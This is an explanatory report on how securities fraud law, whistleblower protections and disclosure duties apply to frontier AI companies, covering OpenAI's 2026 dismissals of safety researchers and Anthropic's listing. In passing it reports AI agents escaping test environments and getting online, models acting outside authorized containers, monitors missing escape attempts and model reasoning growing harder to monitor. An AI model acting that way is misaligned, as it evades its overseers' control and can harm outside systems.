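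The nuisance claim would be more novel. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was poisonous. Other courts have refused to extend nuisance law that far, including Oklahoma's supreme court, which in 2021 threw out an opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. California would have to persuade a judge that a risk of future cyberattacks already harms the public enough to count as a nuisance.

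California wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits it made from the conduct. If the state wins only on deception, the judge could fine OpenAI and forbid it from repeating the misleading assurances. OpenAI might comply by saying less about its test environments. If the state wins on nuisance, the judge could order OpenAI to make the environments safer.

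## Can employees report a false safety claim safely?

California can argue that OpenAI misled the public in June largely because OpenAI later admitted what one of its teams had seen in May. If the company had kept quiet, the members of that team would have held most of the evidence. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 depend even more on employees like these, because investors have to allege specific facts before they can demand documents.

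Two OpenAI employees raised concerns before the Hugging Face break-in, but only with their own executives. On October 29, 2026, 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman about the employees' warnings, made months earlier, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives allegedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter. If the two employees had gone outside the company, their legal protection would have depended on whom they told and exactly what they reported.

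### Reporting to the SEC

The SEC pays for useful tips under a program Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A person qualifies by voluntarily giving the agency original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties and repaid profits. The award is 10% to 30% of the money collected. An employee whose tip had led to Boeing's $201 million settlement could have received between $20.1 million and $60.3 million.

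In most circumstances, the program excludes some insiders, including lawyers, compliance staff and internal auditors. A company might argue that a researcher who checks whether it follows its own safety policy belongs in one of those groups. The exceptions include a compliance officer who reports a problem internally and waits 120 days.

Delphia, Global Predictions, Rimar and Presto each paid less than the $1 million threshold for whistleblower awards in their AI-washing settlements, so those cases alone could not have earned anyone an award. An employee at a frontier AI company could hope for a larger case, but would be risking a valuable job for money that might never come.

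A tipster can remain anonymous by reporting through a lawyer, and the SEC generally has to keep the tipster's identity confidential. These protections work better at a bank with thousands of traders than at an AI lab where only four people watched the test, because the lab may be able to guess who reported it.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements required employees to give up any whistleblower award. The SEC can act on the wording of such an agreement alone, without showing that it silenced anyone or that the company lied. Employees can't sue under the rule.

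Trade secrets are a particular worry for AI staff, because evidence about a model often includes details of how it works. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside safety groups.

### Protection against dismissal

Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-center company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected securities violations. The company fired him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. They can sue directly in federal court to get their job back and recover twice their lost pay. Employees who raise a problem with their manager first, as most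 people would, do not have this protection until they also report it to the SEC in writing.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report internally, to Congress or to a federal agency, but mainly at listed companies. Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company went public in November 2026. OpenAI's employees generally don't have it. A worker fired for reporting must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days and can recover lost pay, but not double that amount.

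Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee's report only if it concerns fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules. An Anthropic engineer who emails a manager that a model is dangerous is probably not protected. If the engineer adds that the company's annual report describes the model as safe, the email may be protected. The engineer needs only a reasonable belief that the company is deceiving investors, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

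*Murray v. UBS* (2024) made whistleblower retaliation cases easier to win. Trevor Murray wrote research for UBS's clients and said that the bank's traders had pressed him to slant his reports. UBS fired him in 2012 after he complained to his supervisor. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury had not found that UBS intended to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. A worker only has to show that the complaint contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the worker anyway.

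In 2025 the appeals court overturned Murray's own victory and ordered a new trial because of how the judge had explained the word "contributed" to the jury. He had lost his job 13 years earlier.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later spoke out about Microsoft's early release of GPT-4, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

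The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman apologized, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that the company also set up a hotline for anonymous concerns.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). They wanted companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements against risk-related criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.

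The next month, a complaint to the SEC by unnamed OpenAI whistleblowers became public. Their lawyers alleged that the company's agreements had:

- banned criticism without an exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC
- required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- made staff waive whistleblower awards

OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process. In October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns.

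If the lawyers described the agreements accurately, this was a strong case. The waiver of awards closely resembles Monolith's, and the SEC would not have had to prove anything about how OpenAI's models behave. But as of early December 2026, the agency is not known to have acted on the complaint. A fine as small as Monolith's would hardly have mattered to OpenAI. Bad publicity led OpenAI to change the agreements within weeks, before the complaint became public.

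### Three reports by one engineer

Suppose an engineer at a publicly traded AI developer in California watches an agent escape from its test environment and get online. The engineer could report this in at least three ways, and the wording of the report affects the engineer's legal protection.

| | Investor deception | Catastrophic risk under SB 53 | Danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineer reports | The company told investors that no agent had ever escaped | An escaped agent could carry out a cyberattack causing over $1 billion in damage | An escaped agent could shut down a small hospital's computers |
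| Main protection | Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley | SB 53 | Little in California; New York has a state law |
| Who can receive the report | The SEC; under Sarbanes-Oxley also managers, Congress and other federal agencies | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and safety colleagues with power to investigate | In New York, managers and public bodies |
| Who is eligible | Anyone who has reported to the SEC in writing; staff of listed companies | Staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | In New York, most workers |
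| Possible award | 10% to 30% of the money collected | None | None |

SB 53 protects covered employees who report that they reasonably believe the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Companies can't use contracts to prevent these reports. Employees who win a retaliation case can recover their legal fees, and the burden of proof is much like the one in *Murray*.

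*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed which workers the law protects. The final wording covers safety staff but probably not outside contractors or a salesperson who overhears that a test went wrong. An engineer who builds test environments might have to argue that their job is covered before a court considered the danger they reported.

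SB 53 protects covered employees who report violations of the law itself, including its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues object that it protects safety disclosures only when the danger reaches the catastrophic threshold, but that limit applies only to warnings about danger. Someone outside the safety team could report the same violation under an older California law that protects any employee who tells a manager or the government about suspected lawbreaking.

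An employee who knows that a safety claim is false therefore has better protection than one who knows only that a model is dangerous. The hospital report is the hardest of the three to make safely, because the likely harm falls below SB 53's threshold and a company that has said nothing about hospitals has not deceived anyone. A lawyer would probably advise the engineer to look for a company statement that the escape contradicts.

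### The bill in Congress and the European channel

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep retaliation cases out of court. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

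Federal employees have had similar protection for decades, so the standard is less radical than it sounds. Companies could object that researchers disagree so much about AI that almost anyone could claim to see a danger. The word "specific" should limit such claims. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone would probably be too general, but a report that agents can get out of a particular test environment would not be.

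Congress has been slow to act on AI safety. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As of early December, Grassley's bill was not known to have become law, either on its own or as part of the defense bill.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act, anonymously and in any official EU language. The Act allows fines for giving the AI Office misleading information, so a report of a false safety claim could lead to a fine if the company had made the same claim to the office.

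Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. None of the American laws in the table does this. But the protection depends on the employment law of EU countries. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to Brussels, but European law would be little help if a California employer fired them for it. Google DeepMind's staff in London are also outside the EU.

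### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company has not published its evidence. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research,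 who had taken part in METR's investigation. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) says they were suspected of leaking model designs. It also says the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, which may help explain why the company was worried about leaks.

The researchers deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They gave differing accounts of why they had lost their jobs, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and Chan:

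- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Wang** said the company told her she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it.
- **Balesni** said he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

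In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) also denied leaking concerns about one of the company's new models to the news site *The Information*. They wrote that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people fired, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is."

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has good reason to protect its model designs, and its staff could have broken the rules while sincerely trying to make AI safer. Many people use disappearing messages for privacy, though doing so may look like concealment, and the messages leave neither side a record of what anyone said. OpenAI's vagueness is harder to defend, because it could have explained which rule each person broke without revealing any secret, and its remaining staff would then know what to avoid.

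OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, saying he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback after removing anything sensitive. He had also sent board members a memo about the company's weak security. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him the memo was why he got "a firing and not a warning." OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

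### Does the law protect talking to an evaluator?

The law probably doesn't protect employees who report a danger to METR, at least not directly. METR is a private nonprofit, so telling it about a danger is not a report to the SEC, Congress or any other authority. Dodd-Frank would cover the three researchers only if they had also written to the SEC about a possible securities violation, and none is known to have done so. Sarbanes-Oxley generally doesn't cover OpenAI, and it doesn't protect reports to outside evaluators. SB 53 doesn't protect those reports either, even though it requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. Grassley's bill would not have changed this, because it protects reports to the government, to Congress and within the company.

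The researchers' better argument would rest on what they told their managers. All three worked on safety, so they may well count as covered employees under SB 53. Korbak had been investigating why the written reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. If he told a manager that the change posed a specific danger of a catastrophe, and the warning contributed to his dismissal, he might have a case. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him anyway for how he handled information. But the three have not publicly described such a warning, and they wrote in their letter that they could raise concerns freely until they were dismissed.

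This gap weakens outside evaluation, which is one of the few ways to check a safety claim before an accident. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained to OpenAI about the limits the company had reportedly placed on METR's audit. When a company restricts access, evaluators need employees who can tell them what to ask for. The fired researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving evaluators even less access.

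An evaluator's contract could solve part of the problem by naming the employees who may speak to the evaluator, listing what they may share, and forbidding the company to punish them for sharing it. The company would keep control of its designs, and people like Korbak would have written permission to speak.

### What the companies promise their staff

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The policy bans retaliation, offers an anonymous hotline and states that employees may still report to government agencies. The policy would not have settled the dispute over the October dismissals, because OpenAI itself decides whether someone raised a concern or mishandled information.

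Anthropic made its main promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and there is a process for bringing reports to the board. Anthropic also promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. That goes further than US retaliation laws, which mostly protect reports to officials and managers. The promise was meant to protect critics like Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic before publicly accusing it of gambling with people's lives. But it only concerns contracts, and doesn't guarantee that employees who criticize the company will keep their jobs.

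Google and Meta ban retaliation in their codes of conduct, which cover every kind of misconduct. As listed companies, they must also give employees a confidential, anonymous way to complain about accounting. That requirement now applies to Anthropic and SpaceX too, but it does not cover complaints about AI safety.

SB 53 requires each large developer to give its safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and violations of the law. The company must give the person who made the report a monthly update, and must inform its directors and officers at least once a quarter. The quarterly reports could later become evidence of what directors knew. The law does not require companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, so outsiders can't easily compare them.

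In October, House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Constantin reports that they also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Such a promise would be voluntary, but it might have legal force. California employers can usually fire people without giving a reason, but the state's courts have sometimes treated an employer's own policies as part of the employment contract. If Altman made a clear public promise, a researcher who was later fired could try to enforce it in court.

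## Do disclosure duties make companies safer or only more guarded?

A company that faces legal trouble over its safety claims can make them more accurate, make fewer of them, or make its AI systems safer so that it has better facts to report. Only safer systems protect the public directly. Lawyers can rewrite a claim in an afternoon, but fixing the problem behind it may take months, so a change in what a company publishes is weak evidence that its practices have changed.

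### When mining companies had to report to investors

The best evidence that disclosure to investors can change conduct comes from American mines. In July 2010, three months after the explosion at Massey's mine, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their annual and quarterly reports. They must also file a Form 8-K whenever a federal inspector finds an imminent danger and orders miners out of the area.

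The government already published these records on its website, so *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) could measure the effect of telling investors separately from the effect of making the facts public. The paper compares mines whose owners file with the SEC with mines whose owners don't. If safety citations had fallen 15% at the SEC-registered mines and 4% at the others, for example, the paper would attribute the difference of 11 percentage points to the new rule.

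According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the Dodd-Frank disclosure rule for mine owners cut safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by 0.9%. Woody writes in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the study covered 151 registered mine owners and counted citations per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections would not explain the drop in citations.

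The drop in citations is more convincing than the drop in injuries because government inspectors write the citations. Companies report their own injuries, and Massey's corrected figures showed how inaccurate such counts can be. Citations fell almost as much as injuries did. Still, registered companies may have felt more public pressure than private ones after the Massey explosion, which could explain some of the difference.

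Investors seem to have noticed facts in SEC filings that they had missed on the government's website. When a company also reported a citation in a Form 8-K, the median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse. Mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much after an imminent-danger order if the company had filed a Form 8-K about it.

The loss in productivity looks modest compared with the loss after a mine disaster. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* estimates that in the second year after a disaster, productivity at other mines in the same state falls 11%, while accident rates fall by 18% to 80%. By that estimate, the lost output is worth about two and a half times as much as the added safety.

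### How much of this applies to AI?

The mining rule makes companies report particular facts on a schedule. Rule 10b-5 and Section 11 mostly punish companies for what they choose to say or for leaving out something another rule requires. The study is therefore good evidence for a new reporting duty but only indirect evidence that fraud suits improve safety. No SEC rule requires an AI developer to report each time an agent escapes its test environment.

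Such a rule would also need an agreed definition of an escape and inspectors to check the count, as mines have. Otherwise a company could improve its record just by looking for escapes less often.

Mine injuries are common enough for a 13% drop to show up in the data. AI catastrophes would be rare, and a developer could halve its minor incidents while the chance of a catastrophe stayed the same or rose. Investors may also react differently, because cutting back on tests can bring an AI company's products to market sooner.

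Woody, who studies securities law, objects that the mining rule stretches materiality "to a breaking point" and doesn't cover mines whose owners aren't registered with the SEC. A similar rule for AI companies would not have covered OpenAI in July 2026, for the same reason.

Results from other reporting laws are mixed. The accounting researcher Sorabh Tomar found that US industrial facilities cut greenhouse-gas emissions by 7.9% after a reporting requirement took effect, apparently because managers could see how they compared with their peers. *The Financially Material Effects of Mandatory Non-Financial Disclosure* (Gibbons, 2023) examined the introduction of disclosure rules in 40 countries and found that companies which had to report on environmental and social matters attracted more institutional investment and changed their own investment and financing. Jackson and colleagues note that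 these laws usually let companies decide how to behave and don't require an outside audit. Their comparison of wealthy countries found that companies under such laws took up more socially responsible activities but did not behave less irresponsibly. That result is discouraging for AI, because a company could add safety programs to its report and keep running dangerous tests.

### Do investors learn from risk factors?

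Much of any risk section is filler. Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, describes S-1s as "mostly repetitious boilerplate" but adds that some parts still matter. Academic research broadly supports him. John Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more risk factors, and that companies emphasized the kinds of risk they faced. Ole-Kristian Hope and colleagues (2016) found that the market reacted more strongly to specific risk factors than to vague ones.

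Investors can be slow to use what they read. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared the wording of companies' reports from one year to the next. Shares in companies that had changed their wording a lot tended to do worse over the following months, especially when the risk factors had changed. Prices had hardly moved when the reports came out, which suggests that most investors hadn't compared them. For Anthropic, the additions may be more useful than the 69,800 words it started with. An early example is the warning it added on November 2 about AI speeding up AI research.

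Many more companies now list AI among their risk factors, but these disclosures are not very informative. Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. The companies wrote most often about legal and competitive risks, and many gave few details about what they were doing to reduce them. Most of these companies use AI rather than develop frontier models, so the study is weak evidence of how candid Anthropic or Google is.

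### Investors' losses and everyone else's

Even a truthful, specific risk factor addresses only the danger to the investment. State of AI says securities law "assumes the worst outcome is financial." But a false safety claim can benefit shareholders. Suppose a company falsely says its agents can't escape their controls, which lets it sell them to hospitals six months early. An agent then shuts down a hospital's computers. If the extra sales outweigh the cost of the accident and the share price holds up, the shareholders have no loss to sue over, and securities law gives the harmed patients no claim.

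When shareholders sue and recover money, much of it comes from other shareholders or from themselves. If an AI company pays $1 billion to settle, a pension fund that owns 1% of the company bears about $10 million of the cost through the value of its shares. If the fund also made 1% of the purchases that the settlement covers, and lawyers take a fifth of the money, it gets $8 million back. Insurance spreads the cost over time but doesn't remove it, because companies pay the premiums.

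Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine popularized the joke that "everything is securities fraud." A company harms someone, its shares fall when the news comes out, and shareholders sue because the company hadn't told them. Critics think such suits give the money to the wrong people and tie the amount to the share price instead of the harm. The settlements support their view. Alphabet paid its investors $350 million over a flaw that exposed users' data, more than Massey's investors received after an explosion that killed 29 people.

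Defenders reply that these suits catch misconduct that regulators miss. Investors' lawyers work for a share of the settlement, so they don't need a budget from Congress or permission from the White House. In *Is Everything Securities Fraud?*, the law professor Emily Strauss found that suits over misconduct whose most direct victims weren't shareholders were less likely to be dismissed than other securities suits, and settled for more. Her findings are evidence against the idea that these suits are mostly frivolous.

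The defenders' argument fits AI well in one respect, because Congress has passed no comprehensive law on frontier models and California's statute did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Investor suits can punish some of the conduct that these gaps leave unpunished. But a class action requires a fall in the share price, which often comes after the accident, so these suits are a poor replacement for an inspector who could stop a dangerous test.

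### Does liability silence safety researchers?

Suppose a researcher writes in a draft system card, "Our monitor missed 6 of 40 escape attempts," and a lawyer changes it to "Our monitoring may not detect every attempt." The new version is harder to use against the company in court, but it is also much less useful to anyone trying to improve monitoring. If fear of lawsuits leads to many edits like this, the law could leave the public knowing less about AI than before.

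Fraud law gives the lawyer little reason to make that edit. An accurate report of a failure doesn't deceive investors, but the vaguer sentence could, because it presents a past event as a mere possibility, as Facebook's warnings did. A careful lawyer would, however, rightly question a claim of success such as "Our monitor catches nearly all escape attempts."

Candor is riskier under other laws. A plaintiff who wants to prove that a company knew its product was dangerous can quote the system card, as the four nonprofits quoted Anthropic's prospectus. Before the prospectus came out, State of AI wrote that if Anthropic used its own staff's language about the danger, it would hand "every plaintiff's lawyer, short seller and hostile senator" a damaging document. If it used milder language, a serving senior researcher would be on record contradicting it, which State of AI thought might be worse.

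A company may also say nothing, which is often the safest course under Rule 10b-5. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but much of the detail in a system card is optional, and a company can leave it out without deceiving anyone.

The evidence is mixed on whether lawsuits make companies disclose less. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) studied 827 securities class actions over companies' disclosures and found that the companies gave investors less information afterward. Joel Houston and colleagues (2019) used court decisions that changed the risk of a suit and found that companies issued fewer earnings forecasts when the risk fell. Companies may publish bad news early to protect themselves from a suit, but prefer to say less after going through one. Both studies concern financial information, which investors demand every quarter. Few investors demand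 the results of tests of whether an AI model can escape its controls, so companies may find it easier to stop disclosing safety information.

In *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, Velikodny (2026) argues that the SEC should treat unsubstantiated claims about AI as automatically material. Companies could respond by keeping better test records or by dropping the claims. He also expects the SEC's new leadership to go easier on ambiguous and aspirational statements, which would reward companies for being vague.

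### Anthropic before and after its listing

Anthropic's publications from June 1, 2026, onward offer a first test of the silencing theory. Anthropic announced that day that it had submitted a draft registration statement. The announcement was guarded, giving no price or number of shares and citing the SEC rule that limits such notices.

The company continued to speak publicly about danger after that. It disclosed several cybersecurity incidents involving its models in July. Hubinger warned about extinction while the SEC process was under way, and Amodei published his essay on the training delay after the listing. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The essay showed more willingness to make sacrifices for safety than he had found in the prospectus, so the prospectus may have been the more guarded document.

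Anthropic was less forthcoming when a congressman asked for records. In a follow-up letter on September 2, Representative Casar's office (2026) complained that the company had not released its logs or fully answered most of his questions about the July incidents. One unanswered question was how many times in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorized container. The coming IPO may have made the lawyers cautious, but there are other possible reasons: logs can reveal security weaknesses, and many companies resist requests that are not legally binding.

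A proper comparison would count the specific failures reported in each system card before June, between June and November, and after the listing. It would also have to allow for changes in the models, because a more capable model may fail in more notable ways. By early December the shares had traded for less than three weeks, so there is too little material from after the listing to count.

### Selective enforcement

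Officials can also use these laws to punish a company for its opinions. Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The company listed possible consequences including investigations, selectively applied rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Anthropic did not name President Trump and said it expected to continue its political advocacy.

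Anthropic had grounds for the warning. It had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. In August a federal district court found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, though a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, according to Nolan. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had sent technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control while Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated having thrown the company out of his building. In August, five Democratic senators complained about federal oversight of AI more broadly. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, calls oversight of new models unpredictable.

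None of this shows that the SEC or the Justice Department would bring a false case, but a government can enforce the law selectively even if every case it brings is true. If two companies exaggerate their testing and prosecutors pursue only the one that criticized the president, the other learns to avoid offending the president rather than to describe its testing accurately.

Democrats used the IPO to press Anthropic as well. On October 27, Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that she was deeply concerned about the risks in the prospectus. She asked whether the company's safety controls kept up with its models' abilities and how the IPO proceeds would affect the danger, according to Yang (2026) of the Chinese news site DoNews. The same day, three senior House Democrats asked five companies to list every known case of a model getting out of control or bypassing its safeguards. They also wanted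 notice of any new case within 48 hours, or 24 if it involved critical infrastructure. Nobody had to comply, but the House Democrats asked for the kind of countable facts that the mining rule requires.

### Can a company exaggerate the danger?

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made the opposite complaint in an October 5 letter, accusing Amodei of an "alarmist approach" to AI (Stan, 2026, *Senator Bernie Moreno accuses Anthropic's Amodei of 'alarmist' AI talk*). Moreno did not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction. He cited Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei's 25% estimate, and wanted Amodei to talk more about how the technology could defend the country.

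In answer to Moreno's question, securities law lets a company sell shares in a dangerous business if it tells buyers about the danger. Moreno did not identify a false statement, and a sincere estimate of 25% isn't fraud even if most experts would give a lower one. If Anthropic had taken his advice and played up the benefits in its prospectus, it would have increased its legal risk.

He was closer to a real problem than his letter suggests, because a company can mislead investors by overstating danger. A warning that a model is too powerful to release is also a boast about its capabilities. If the company's own tests showed that the model lacked those capabilities, investors who bought because of the warning could sue, much as Kubient's investors might have sued over its false claims about fraud detection. A company might also hide a business problem by saying it had delayed a model for safety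 when in fact it had run short of computing power, and the records of its computing contracts could prove it.

Exaggerating a danger can hurt sellers too. If executives publicly called a danger grave but privately thought it minor, and the shares fell, people who sold at the lower price could have a claim under Rule 10b-5. They would need evidence of what the executives believed. In Anthropic's case, the public record suggests the opposite of exaggeration, since its staff described the danger more starkly than its prospectus did.
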